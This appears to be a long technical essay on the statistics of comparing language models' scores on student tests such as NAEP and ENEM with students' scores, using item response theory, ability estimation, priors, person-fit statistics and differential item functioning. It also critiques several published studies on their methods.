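Asking each question many times reduces the margin of error only slightly. Suppose a model always gets 34 of the 54 items right, always gets 8 wrong and has an even chance on the other 12. Its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Averaging ten runs removes most of this variation, but the margin of error in estimating its score on similar questions only falls from about 12 points to 10, because there are still just 54 items.

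Translating the questions has the same limitation. After filtering for text-only, multiple-choice items, *mmPISA-bench* (2026) has 25 PISA questions in 43 languages, so each model gives 1,075 answers. If a model's answers to the same question in different languages correlate at 0.5, the 1,075 answers carry about as much information as 49 independent ones. Reading questions that share a passage have a milder version of this problem.

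Fifty-four items are enough to detect a large gap between a model and students. If students average 50 percent on a set of that size and a model gets 80 percent, the 30-point gap is far outside the margin of error, even after including NAEP's own sampling error, which is tiny by comparison. The GPT-4-era studies could therefore show that a model scored well above the student average, but they had too few items to rank models with similar scores.

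### From a higher score to "outperforms students"

A model can outperform the average student and still score below many students, so a score above the average doesn't show that it outperforms students in general. Suppose students average 51 percent on a mathematics test, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a model gets 60 percent. If students' scores follow a normal curve, about a third of them beat the model. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* covers a sample that represents about 33 million 15-year-olds, and a third of that population would be about 11 million students.

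Students may also know more than their answers show. The OECD notes that they do not study for PISA and that the results do not affect their grades. Bored students also lose nothing by guessing on NAEP. If a tenth of students guess at every four-option question and the rest average 65 percent, the overall average is 61 percent. Written questions take more effort, so low motivation should increase the models' lead on them. Wei found that the models' lead over students was much smaller on multiple-choice items than on other types, although students' lucky guesses would also produce that pattern.

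Unlike NAEP, the Korean exam is one that students prepare for over years and that their university places depend on. A near-perfect score on it is therefore better evidence that a model can match well-prepared students than a high NAEP score is. But the students had 100 minutes for 30 mathematics questions, a limit that keeps some of them from finishing and doesn't affect a model that needs only minutes.

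Because each NAEP student took only part of the test, the spread of students' total scores on a model's question set is unknown. Percent correct alone therefore can't show what share of students would have outscored the model. Estimating that share requires measuring the model's ability on the students' scale. Without that measurement, the results can show only whether the model answered a larger share of these questions correctly than students did on average.

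## Estimating a model's ability on the student scale

Placing a model on the students' scale requires the test items, their IRT parameters and a key linking each item to its parameters. NAEP publishes all three, which is unusual. In a tutorial for school districts, Klugman surveyed the 15 largest US states as of August 2020 and found a dependable key only for New York's Regents exams. With NAEP's materials, a researcher can hold the published parameters fixed and find the ability that best fits the model's answers. This calculation assumes that the curves fitted to students' answers also describe the model's answers.

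### From answers to an ability estimate

The estimate starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole pattern of right and wrong answers at a given ability θ. The likelihood is the product of P(θ) for every item the model answered correctly and 1 − P(θ) for every item it missed. *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) explains that the maximum likelihood estimate is the ability at which the observed pattern is most probable.

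Block R4 of the 2019 grade 8 reading test has six multiple-choice items. The parameters below come from NCES, and the last two columns are calculated with its three-parameter formula, including the constant 1.7.

| Item | a | b | c | Chance correct at θ = 0 | Chance correct at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R080001 | 1.45 | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.742 | 0.997 |
| R080002 | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.394 | 0.942 |
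| R080003 | 0.73 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.654 | 0.952 |
| R080004 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.592 | 0.994 |
| R080006 | 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.525 | 0.987 |
| R080008 | 0.67 | 2.18 | 0.34 | 0.391 | 0.636 |

Suppose a model misses only R080008. The likelihood at the two abilities is:

- θ = 0: 0.742 × 0.394 × 0.654 × 0.592 × 0.525 × (1 − 0.391) = 0.036
- θ = 2: 0.997 × 0.942 × 0.952 × 0.994 × 0.987 × (1 − 0.636) = 0.32

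An ability of 2 therefore explains these answers about nine times as well as an ability of 0. Repeating the calculation at other values, and for two other invented patterns, gives the following likelihoods in percent:

| θ | Missed only R080008 | Missed only R080004 | All six right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 26 | 1.7 | 24 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.35 | 56 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.04 | 79 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.004 | 92 |

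For the model that missed only R080008, the likelihood peaks at θ = 1.64, which this subscale's constants convert to 38.55 × 1.64 + 266.57, or about 330. For the model that missed only R080004, the peak is at θ = 0.52, or about 287. The average eighth-grade reading score that year was 263, according to NCES's *Reading Performance* (2023), but that score is a composite of both reading subscales.

The standard error is smaller when the likelihood peaks more sharply. It equals 1/√(−ℓ″), where ℓ″ is the second derivative of the log-likelihood at its maximum. For the estimate of 330, it is 1.02 on the θ scale, or 39 points. A common alternative replaces −ℓ″ with its expected value over all the response patterns that a test taker of that ability might produce, and gives 43 points. For the estimate of 287, the standard error is 0.62, or 24 points.

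These figures are rough because, with six items, the likelihood curve is lopsided. A 95 percent interval taken directly from the likelihood runs from about 270 to 436, much farther above the estimate than below it. Even that interval is somewhat too narrow, because NCES treats the item parameters as known once it has estimated them, so the calculation leaves out the error in those estimates. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the answers are independent at a given ability, which is doubtful when all the questions concern one passage.

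### Why five right can mean 287 or 330

It is tempting to explain the 43-point gap by difficulty, since R080008 is the hardest item in the block and missing it is easy to forgive. Working out the estimate for each possible single miss shows that discrimination matters more:

| Only item missed | a | b | Estimated θ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R080004 | 1.45 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 287 |
| R080001 | 1.45 | −0.09 | 0.53 | 287 |
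| R080006 | 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 290 |
| R080002 | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 299 |
| R080003 | 0.73 | −0.20 | 1.12 | 310 |
| R080008 | 0.67 | 2.18 | 1.64 | 330 |

R080003 has the lowest b of the six, yet missing it lowers the ability estimate less than missing R080002, which is much harder. The curve for R080003 rises slowly, so even a good reader has a fair chance of getting it wrong. R080004 has a steep curve, and a test taker at θ = 1.64 would miss it less than 2 percent of the time, so one miss is strong evidence against an ability that high.

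In a two-parameter model, which has no guessing parameter, test takers who take the same items get the same ability estimate whenever the a values (discriminations) of their correct items add up to the same total, whatever the b values (difficulties). Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* shows this with a two-item test, where getting only the more discriminating item right earns a higher estimate than getting only the other right. Adding a guessing parameter makes difficulty matter, because a correct answer to a hard item is weaker evidence of ability when it could easily be luck.

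A simpler method, number-correct scoring, ignores which items the model missed. The researcher adds up the six curves and finds the θ at which the expected total is five. That θ is about 1.16, so any model that answers five items correctly scores 311.

Scoring by pattern gets more information from the same answers if the students' curves hold for the model. If they don't, it can mislead. Livingston warns that a test taker who gets hard items right and easy ones wrong may receive an estimate far from their actual ability. Language models sometimes answer this way. It seems sensible to compute both scores and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the curves may not fit.

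### Perfect scores and the ceiling

A model that gets all six items right has no finite estimate. The likelihood of a perfect score is 56 percent at θ = 2, 79 percent at 3 and 92 percent at 4, and it keeps rising toward 100 without a peak. Software may return infinity or a limit set by its programmer. NCES resets any converted score above 500 to 500, so someone who copied that rule could report a score of 500 based on six reading questions. On this subscale, 500 corresponds to θ = 6.05, but the b of the hardest of the six items converts to only 351.

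Klugman's tutorial shows the problem on a longer test, built from 31 items in the 2013 fourth-grade mathematics assessment. It uses number-correct scoring:

| Items right | 20 | 21 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 251 | 256 | 303 | 315 | 335 | 355 |

In the middle, one more right answer adds about 5 points, but near the top it adds 20. The 355 is not an estimate at all, because the code simply repeats the last step upward. (Anyone reusing the code should also know that its appendices divide NAEP's a values by 1.7 where they should multiply, which makes the printed standard errors two or three times too large.)

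Psychometricians describe this loss of precision with the information function, which is one divided by the square of the standard error. An item gives the most information where its curve is steep and almost none at abilities where nearly everyone gets it right. For the six R4 items, the expected standard error is 23 points at θ = 0.52 but 82 points at θ = 3. At θ = 3, R080008 alone supplies about 70 percent of the information.

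Adding items reduces the standard error slowly. With 240 items in the same mix, it would be about 4 points at θ = 0.52 and 13 at θ = 3. A real item pool would have a larger standard error at high θ, because hard items like R080008 are scarce. It is the only one of the 45 multiple-choice items in the 2019 table for grade 8 informational reading with a b above 1.3.

Small flaws in a test also matter a great deal near the ceiling. If the answer key for R080004 were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would get an estimate of 287 instead of having no finite estimate. A strong model makes few mistakes on these tests, so its score can depend mainly on a misprint or an ambiguous option.

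The usual remedy is Bayesian. The researcher chooses a prior, which is a distribution of plausible abilities before any answers are seen, multiplies it by the likelihood, and takes the mean of the resulting distribution. This always gives a finite estimate. With a normal prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, six right answers give θ = 1.27, or a score of 316. Widening the standard deviation to 2 gives θ = 2.43, or 360. The answers are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of prior. The prior also affects the estimate when a model misses an item. With the narrower prior, the model that missed only R080008 falls from 330 to about 306.

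The narrower prior is reasonable for students because an eighth-grader who takes the test comes from the population of eighth-graders, and perfect scores are rare in that population. Briggs found two among 1,500 Colorado students who took a 31-item mathematics test. A language model is not a random draw from the eighth grade, and strong models now commonly get perfect scores. For example, o3 got one in languages in *Alvorada-Bench*.

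*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* traces the common fixes for extreme scores to the assumption that we only give people tests we think are relevant to them, so a perfect score probably means an ability only slightly beyond the test's range. This is reasonable for a child in the right grade, but it has no basis for a frontier model taking an eighth-grade test, because the researcher already knows the test is too easy.

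Livingston describes a way to avoid most of this trouble, which is to report the test taker's expected number of correct answers on a fixed set of items instead of θ. Between θ = 2 and θ = 4, the NAEP score rises by 77 points, but the expected number correct on the six R4 items rises only from 5.5 to 5.9. We can therefore estimate a near-perfect model's expected percent correct on similar items quite well, even though we hardly know its θ. I wouldn't make a stronger claim about such a model than its expected percent correct supports.

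### Percentiles from percent correct

Srivatsa and colleagues took a shorter route to the student scale. They did not use NCES's parameters. Instead they used the Rasch model, the simplest form of IRT, in which items differ only in difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

They calculated each item's difficulty from the share *p* of students who answered it correctly, as b = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). An item that 60 percent of students get right has b = −0.41. They then estimated each model's ability, θ, by maximum likelihood and converted it to a percentile, assuming that students' abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

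The 11 models included several versions of Llama and Qwen, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two models tuned for teaching, SocraticLM and LearnLM. Each answered the 489 mathematics and reading items normally and then when prompted to act as an average student in the grade. The table gives percentiles for six of the models, with the normal result before the arrow and the role-play result after it.

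| Model | Math 4 | Math 8 | Math 12 | Reading 4 | Reading 8 | Reading 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 → 98.3 | 98.5 → 99.5 | 95.1 → 99.3 | 99.3 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 86.7 → 86.8 |
| LearnLM | 99.8 → 75.3 | 99.7 → 93.6 | 98.9 → 98.4 | 99.9 → 24.5 | 94.9 → 53.3 | 65.1 → 58.7 |
| SocraticLM | 99.3 → 96.8 | 99.7 → 99.3 | 97.0 → 98.4 | 59.8 → 63.9 | 34.0 → 39.1 | 32.6 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 → 18.5 | 99.3 → 22.5 | 96.1 → 30.3 | 98.2 → 5.2 | 98.2 → 7.8 | 77.9 → 30.2 |
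| GPT-3.5 | 89.0 → 44.7 | 70.8 → 11.7 | 79.5 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 61.8 | 98.2 → 65.9 | 68.3 → 43.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 → 58.9 | 43.5 → 49.0 | 63.7 → 57.8 | 94.3 → 67.9 | 84.8 → 69.1 | 83.9 → 55.5 |

Role-play reduced the models' mean distance from the 50th percentile by 4 to 13 points, depending on grade and subject, but left it between 15 and 31 points. The effect varied widely by model. The instruction barely affected o3-mini but moved Qwen2.5-7B from far above the average fourth-grade reader to far below. Tuning for teaching did not make a model better at imitating students.

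The shortest of the three role-play prompts only assigned the role, and another added that the model's reasoning and mistakes should suit the grade. The most detailed prompt, which changed scores the most, told the model to decide whether an average student would probably get the question right, then to answer correctly if so and give the most likely wrong answer if not.

That last prompt would fail even if a model followed it perfectly. Suppose 60 percent of students answer each item correctly. The average student is then more likely than not to get each item right, so a model that knew this would answer every item correctly and finish near the top of the scale instead of the middle. To imitate the average student, it would have to get 40 percent of the items wrong.

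The role-play results may also look better than they should. For each model and subject, Srivatsa and colleagues list a best prompt, the one whose average percentile on these same items came closest to 50. If the published percentiles come from those prompts, as seems likely, they would probably fall further from 50 on new items.

### Testing the percentiles

The Rasch formula gives every item a slope of 1. Fixing the students' standard deviation at 1 as well is a strong assumption, because the data should determine one of the two. NAEP's parameters suggest that a slope of 1 is too low. For the 45 multiple-choice items in grade 8 informational reading in 2019, the discrimination parameter a averages 0.99, which gives a slope of about 1.7 after multiplying by the constant in NCES's formula.

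The table below shows how much this matters in a simple case where 60 percent of students answer each item correctly and a model gets 95 percent right. The first row follows Srivatsa and colleagues' formulas. The other two use NAEP's slope and a difficulty calculated by averaging over the spread of student ability.

| Assumption | Model's θ | Percentile | Students above the model |
|---|---|---|---|
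| Slope 1, no guessing | 2.54 | 99th | 1 in 180 |
| Slope 1.7, no guessing | 1.37 | 92nd | 1 in 12 |
| Slope 1.7, guessing of 0.22 | 1.62 | 95th | 1 in 19 |

The percentages correct are the same in every row, but the number of students ahead of the model varies by a factor of 15. A low slope means ability has little effect on the chance of a correct answer, so a 35-point lead in percent correct seems to require very high ability.

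The same correction, applied roughly to a published result, lowers o3-mini's percentile in grade 8 mathematics. The model got 91 percent right and was reported at the 98.5th percentile. The percentiles of the weaker models imply that students averaged about 58 percent. If all the items were equally hard, NAEP's slope would put o3-mini near the 85th percentile, or near the 90th after allowing for guessing. The main finding still holds, because a model that beats the students' average percent correct is above the 50th percentile whatever the slope. But the high percentiles are probably exaggerated.

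They are also imprecise. On the 72 grade 8 reading items, going from 66 right to 69 moves a model from the 94.9th percentile to the 99.1st, which cuts the share of students ahead of it from about 5 percent to 1 percent. The tables give no standard errors, but the Rasch formula implies a standard error of at least 0.59 for 69 right. The 95 percent interval would then run from about the 89th percentile to beyond the 99.9th.

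In a Rasch model, test takers with the same total on the same items get the same θ. Within each grade and subject, the percentiles are therefore percent correct on another scale, so the two can be checked against each other. In fourth-grade mathematics, Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-13B are both at the 63.7th percentile, but their listed accuracies are 65.9 and 78.0 percent. LLaMA2-70B has the same listed accuracy as Mistral-7B but is at the 85.5th percentile. The two Llama models are reversed in the same way in the other grades and in reading, so their rows must have been swapped in one of the tables. This matters because the paper names LLaMA2-13B as a model that resembles average students in mathematics.

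The percentile bands in its guidelines are also in the wrong places:

| Distance from the average student | Band in the paper | Correct band |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 6.68 to 93.32 | 15.87 to 84.13 |
| ±1.5 | 2.28 to 97.72 | 6.68 to 93.32 |
| ±2 | 15.87 to 84.13 | 2.28 to 97.72 |

Under the guidelines, a model can stand in for the average student if it falls within ±1. Of the 66 role-play results, 48 fall inside the printed band and 41 inside the correct one. GPT-3.5, the paper's example of a suitable model, still passes in five of six cases. Even the correct band is generous, because it includes 68 percent of students. In grade 8 informational reading, it extends 39 points each way, or about four years of growth at roughly ten points a year.

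### Comparing percentiles across grades

The guidelines also require a model's ability to rise with grade when it imitates older students, as NAEP's average reading scores do. We can't test this with the percentiles, because each grade's ability scale has its own zero. A model that imitated all three grades perfectly would be at the 50th percentile in each. A model whose ability never changed should fall in percentile as the grade rises, because older students read better.

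This may also explain why the models seemed to match twelfth-graders best in reading. Their mean distance from the 50th percentile was 25 points in grade 12, compared with 42 in grade 4. That distance may be smaller only because twelfth-graders read better than fourth-graders, even if the models behaved no more like students in grade 12.

Converting the estimates to NAEP's reporting scale would not make them comparable across grades, because scores on that scale are not comparable across grades either. According to Thissen, a cross-grade comparison would need evidence that eighth-graders who score around 267 on their own test would also score around 267 on the twelfth-grade test. He found too little evidence for such comparisons and recommended discouraging them.

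A better test of role-play would be to give a model the same eighth-grade questions three times, asking it to answer as a student in grade 4, then grade 8, then grade 12, and see whether its percent correct rises. This test needs no common scale, although only the grade 8 result could be compared with the results of NAEP's students.

NAEP scales the five areas of mathematics separately, so a composite score requires estimating θ for each area, converting each estimate with that area's constants, and taking a weighted average. Klugman's code uses weights of 40, 20, 15, 10 and 15 percent for grade 4 in 2013. In a set with only 19 geometry items, the geometry estimate would be imprecise. A perfect score in any area would leave the composite without a finite value.

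### Official parameters and the Brazilian exam

Brazil's ENEM allows a closer comparison, because the government also publishes the item parameters it uses to score candidates. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, gave ten language models the 2022 and 2023 exams and scored their answers with the official three-parameter model. Like the exam agency, they used a Bayesian estimate with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

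Unlike in the Rasch model, equal totals can produce different ability estimates. GPT-4o got 134 of 179 questions right and DeepSeek R1 got 135, but their estimated abilities were 1.73 and 1.27. In human sciences, o1 and o3-mini each missed one question out of 45, but their estimates were 1.96 and 2.46 because they missed different questions.

Gaps like these also occur among human candidates. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) found that the share of correct answers explains 88 percent of the variation in their ENEM scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Because the other 12 percent is unexplained, scores typically deviate from the value this share predicts by about a third of a standard deviation, so two candidates with equal totals could easily differ by nearly as much as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 did.

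Another weakness of the overall estimates is that no candidate has a comparable score. Taschetto and Fileto also pooled the questions from all four subject areas to get a single θ, but the exam agency scores each area separately. The results by area are easier to interpret. In mathematics, GPT-4o got 30 percent right and DeepSeek R1 got 68 percent, while in human sciences GPT-4o got 96 percent and DeepSeek R1 got 82 percent. These percentages are enough to show, without IRT, that the models have different strengths.

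Taschetto and Fileto also fitted a model with four related abilities, one per area. Its estimates differed from those fitted separately for each area by no more than 0.12, so it added little. In mathematics, Llama 4 Scout got 27 percent right and received an estimate of 0.80, well above the average candidate, while Llama 4 Maverick got 32 percent right and received −0.62. An unusual pattern of right and wrong answers or a sign error could produce this, so the result deserves checking against the individual answers.

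The prior also affects estimates at the top of the ENEM scale. OpenAI's o3 answered every human sciences question correctly, so the likelihood had no peak and the prior determined how high the estimate went, which was 2.69. In mathematics, o3 got 84 percent right and received an estimate of 2.63. The mathematics questions were harder, so they could still distinguish among very strong candidates.

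## Checking whether students' item statistics hold for models

An ability estimate for a language model depends on probabilities that NCES worked out for students. If the likelihood includes a factor of 0.94 for an item, that figure is the share of students at that ability who answer it correctly, and the estimate makes sense only if the figure also holds for the model. This is the condition of measurement invariance:

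P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ)

A student and a model with the same ability, θ, should have the same chance of answering any given item correctly. A model can still get many more items right than students do, as long as its higher θ predicts the size of its lead on each item.

The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing measurements between populations. Its example of a failure is a personality test, so it does not establish whether invariance fails for reading or mathematics tests, but there are reasons to expect failures there too. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which fits one IRT model to people and AI question-answering systems, argues that a single skill scale is too limiting to tell them apart. Skills that go together in nearly all students, such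 as arithmetic and reading a clock face, may not go together in a model.

### An easy item wrong and a hard one right

Among the multiple-choice items in NCES's grade 8 reading parameters for 2019, R060104 is fairly easy (a = 0.86, b = −0.75, c = 0.22) and R080002 is harder (a = 1.11, b = 0.66, c = 0.22). The table gives the probability, in percent, of getting only one of them right.

| θ | Only the easy item right | Only the hard item right |
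|---|---|---|
| −3 | 19 | 17 |
| −2 | 25 | 15 |
| −1 | 40 | 12 |
| 0 | 49 | 8 |
| 1 | 25 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |

For a student who gets only the easy item right, the likelihood peaks at θ = −0.19, or a score of about 259. For a model that gets only the hard item right, the likelihood has no peak and keeps rising as θ falls. Under the students' curves, the best explanation is that the test taker knows nothing and made one lucky guess. Adding the normal prior for students gives the model an ordinary-looking score of about 249.

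Suppose the researcher then shuffles the options and runs both items 20 times, and the model gets the hard one right and the easy one wrong every time. The model clearly isn't guessing, but no value of θ fits these results, because a student who could reliably answer R080002 would almost never miss R060104. The curves are therefore wrong for this model, and the 249 does not describe it.

A single attempt at two items would show much less, because the published parameters imply that about 8 percent of eighth-graders would get the hard item right and the easy one wrong. The checks below therefore need many items. Most of these checks need no statistics beyond those that NCES publishes.

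| Check | NAEP statistics it uses | Student records needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of item difficulty | Percent correct or b | No |
| Observed against predicted success | a, b and c | No |
| Person fit | a, b and c, or percent correct | Only to compare the model with real students |
| Differential item functioning | Each student's answers | Yes |

### Are the same items hard?

The quickest check is to correlate the percentage of students who answered each item correctly with the model's success on that item. A single right or wrong answer per item is a crude measure of success, so researchers use the share of correct answers over repeated runs or the probability the model assigns to the right option.

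Säuberli and colleagues took the second approach with 18 open models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had each model reply with only a letter and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Large models put nearly all the probability on one option, unlike a population of students, so the researchers applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each option by a constant T before converting the scores to probabilities. If a model gives the right option 97 percent and the other three 1 percent each, T = 3 changes these to about 60 percent and 13 percent each.

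They chose T separately for each model, subject and grade to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the students' answers on the same items. This makes the results a best case, yet on the 549 NAEP items no model matched students' choices significantly better than a simple baseline that gives the right answer the same probability on every item and splits the rest equally. The models usually identified the right answer but did not predict which wrong options attract students.

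The correlations with item difficulty were weak too. Most of the significant ones were in reading and eighth-grade history, and model size made no clear difference. The strongest results came from a second dataset, a Cambridge test for learners of English, where the correlations for the easiest level ranged from 0.32 to 0.56.

Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with predictions from the students' curves and found some significantly negative correlations in fourth-grade history, but the samples are small. The 204 history items cover three grades and four scales, which leaves about 17 items per combination, and a correlation from that few items must be beyond about ±0.48 to be significant. The models also resembled one another far more than they resembled students, so finding the same negative correlation in several models is not much stronger evidence than finding it in one. Images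 in history items may also have contributed to the negative correlations, because the models saw only descriptions of the images.

A year earlier, *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar comparison with a population of models. It used 50 mathematics questions and 150 students, mostly aged 11 and 12, from the British learning platform Eedi. Ten open models answered each question 15 times at varying temperatures, which gave 150 sets of answers to compare with the students'. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to each group and correlated the two sets of difficulties. Difficulties from other samples of 150 students correlated with those from the first at 0.93, which is about the highest figure a group of models could be expected to reach, but the correlation for the mixed group of models was far lower.

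Telling a model to answer as a particular student helped somewhat. With the best prompts, Llama-8B and GPT-3.5 reached 0.58, while GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, reached only 0.20. These models are old, but later studies can still use the ceiling of 0.93 as a reference.

He-Yueya and colleagues also show why matching total scores cannot replace this check. They shuffled each student's right and wrong marks among the 50 questions. Every student kept the same total, so the distribution of scores was identical, but the correlation between the questions' difficulties before and after the shuffle was 0.07.

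A high correlation does not rule out serious problems. In He-Yueya and colleagues' simulations with 50 items and 200 test takers per group, the correlation averaged 0.95 when every item worked the same way in both groups, 0.87 when five items worked differently, and 0.81 when ten did. The correlation also ignores discrimination, which has a large effect on θ. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that a hard item need not separate strong students from weak ones, and finds that models are poor at identifying which reading items do.

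### Predicting difficulty with simulated students

Acquaye and colleagues reported correlations of up to 0.82 for NAEP mathematics, but their models played simulated classrooms of 300 students (75 below basic, 105 basic, 75 proficient and 45 advanced) instead of answering as themselves. Those correlations therefore measure something different and do not contradict these results.

This setup gives the model a range of abilities. An item looks easy if the model gets it right in all four roles, and hard if it gets it right only as an advanced student. Säuberli and colleagues had only the model's confidence in its own answer, which is nearly always high for a strong model, regardless of how many children would get the item wrong. Acquaye and colleagues' prompts also described what students at each level can do, information that Säuberli and colleagues' models lacked. Mathematics may also be easier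 to predict than history.

Gemma-2-9B's correlations varied considerably with how the class was simulated. With 50 unnamed students, they were 0.62 in grade 4, 0.57 in grade 8 and 0.67 in grade 12. Increasing the class to 300 raised them to 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74. Giving the 50 students varied first names worked at least as well, with correlations of 0.72, 0.66 and 0.74. The reason is unknown, but the names might make the prompts more specific or elicit stereotypes from the model.

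The highest correlations, including the 0.82, come from averaging three Gemma models picked for doing well on these same items, so they are probably a little too high. Averaging all ten models, with no selection, still gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74. That is good enough to sort draft items roughly by difficulty before trying them on children, but not to replace the trial. If percent correct varies between items with a standard deviation of 18 points, a correlation of 0.75 leaves a typical error of about 12 points per item.

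The simulated students were much worse at reproducing students' mistakes. Their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on 31 to 47 percent of items. Guessing among the three wrong options on a four-option item would produce a match 33 percent of the time, not the 25 percent that Acquaye and colleagues give, so the weakest models did no better than chance.

Predicted difficulties can also correlate well with actual ones while being consistently too high or too low. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a test of ten models on 1,031 items from a Brazilian national exam, in which the models consistently underestimated difficulty. It also warns that simulated students tend to be too alike. If nearly all of them answer the easy items correctly, their answers can't show which of those items are easiest, and the estimated difficulties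 bunch together.

In *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, Maeda (2024) departed further from ordinary testing by training the models on student statistics. He fine-tuned 61 copies of a small language model on 396 English grammar items with known parameters, using one copy for each ability level from −3 to 3. On 70 new items, the predicted chances of success correlated with the true ones at 0.82, with a typical error of 18 percentage points. That correlation seems to cover all ability levels together, so part of it probably reflects abler students doing better on every item.

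None of this makes a model's own θ more trustworthy, because even a model that perfectly predicts which items children find hard may get different items wrong when it answers as itself.

### Observed and predicted success

A more direct check uses the θ already estimated for the model and the published curves to predict its chance of success on every item. The researcher groups the items by that prediction and counts how many the model got right in each group. Suppose the predictions for the 40 easiest items average 95 percent, so the model should get about 38 right, but it gets 34. If the predictions were correct, a score that low would occur about 1.4 percent of the time.

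Estimating θ twice, once from the easy items and once from the hard ones, tests whether the students' item curves hold for a model. If they do, the two estimates should agree. But a model might get 85 percent right on both easy items like R060104 and hard items like R080002, because the things that make reading hard for children make no difference to it. The easy items would then place it at 276 and the hard ones at 321, and an estimate from both would fall somewhere in between, depending on how many of each the researcher included. This check needs no new data and should accompany every published θ.

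Säuberli and colleagues compared observed and predicted success more loosely. They treated each model, after temperature scaling, as an average student and correlated its probabilities with the curves' predictions at θ = 0. These correlations were low. As a control, they correlated the students' own percent correct with the same predictions, and the result was close to 1. The predictions are therefore sound for students, and the low correlations are due to the models.

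The formula in their paper leaves out NAEP's constant of 1.7, and they do not say whether their code includes it. Leaving it out shifts the predicted chances of success but barely changes how items compare. For the 13 multiple-choice items in blocks R3 and R4, the predictions with and without the constant correlate at 0.99. On items like these, the omission could shift a correlation by at most slightly more than 0.1, so it can't explain the weak results. Their data and code are public, so anyone can run the analysis both ways.

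The omission would matter much more if someone used the formula to estimate ability, because an 85 percent success rate on items like R080002 would then give a score of 342 instead of 321.

### Person fit

A person-fit statistic condenses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers into one number that shows how unusual it is for someone of that ability. One of the most popular is l_z, which starts from the log-likelihood of the answers:

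l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of success from the item's curve. The statistic compares l with its expected value E and variance V:

- l_z = (l − E) / √V
- E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]
- V = Σ P(1 − P)[ln(P / (1 − P))]²

A large negative value means the answers are less likely than expected, usually because the test-taker missed easy items and got hard ones right.

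At θ = 1, a test taker should get about 11 of the 13 multiple-choice items in blocks R3 and R4 right. A model that misses only the two items hardest at that ability has l_z = 0.97, while one that misses only the two easiest has l_z = −1.70, just past the usual cutoff of −1.645. So even a strange pattern hardly stands out on 13 items. Missing the easiest items in the same proportion on a 130-item test would give l_z = −5.4, which chance could not plausibly explain.

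The cutoff assumes that l_z follows a standard normal distribution, but Tom Snijders showed in 2001 that this fails when θ is estimated rather than known. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains the problem and offers a simpler way to derive a corrected version. The uncorrected statistic usually flags too few test takers. A researcher can also find the right cutoff by simulation, using only the published parameters. The researcher generates answers for 10,000 simulated students at the model's θ, re-estimates each student's ability, and counts how many have a lower l_z than the model.

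Real students don't follow the curves perfectly either. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's and models' self-ratings of digital skills using infit, a statistic that is near 1 when answers vary as much as expected. Values below 0.70 indicate answers that are too regular. On the computer questions, 38 percent of people and 43 percent of model records fell below 0.70, and on the mobile-device questions, 37 percent and 53 percent did. Self-ratings are not an achievement test, but these results show why a misfit rate for models is hard to interpret without one for people. For NAEP, calculating the human rate would require student records.

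In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) had such records for two other tests: a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students, and a 20-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took both tests 20 times.

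The simplest of their four statistics, G, counts the pairs of items in which a test taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. The model in the two-item example has G = 1. Computing G requires only the items' order of difficulty, so a researcher could compute it for a model on NAEP by ranking the items by students' percent correct. All four statistics were significantly higher for every chatbot than for students on both tests, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹³.

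Those p-values are far too small, because 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent test takers. If Claude misreads a diagram, it may do so in most of its runs. The consistency of the results across three chatbots and two very different tests is better evidence that the chatbots' patterns differ from students'.

The difference shrank as Strugatski and Alexandron raised the chatbots' share of the sample. At 25 percent, most of the comparisons were no longer significant, partly because the chatbots' own answers had begun to affect which items counted as easy, and partly because the comparison group had fallen from 380 students to 60. A study of NAEP avoids the first problem if it ranks items by difficulty using only students' answers.

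### Differential item functioning

Person fit can show that a model's answers are odd, but not which items are responsible. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) examine one item at a time and ask whether models and students of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. A common method is logistic regression:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the test taker's number of right answers on the other items, and G is 1 for a model and 0 for a student. A nonzero β₂ means that one group has an advantage on the item, and a nonzero β₃ means that the advantage changes with ability.

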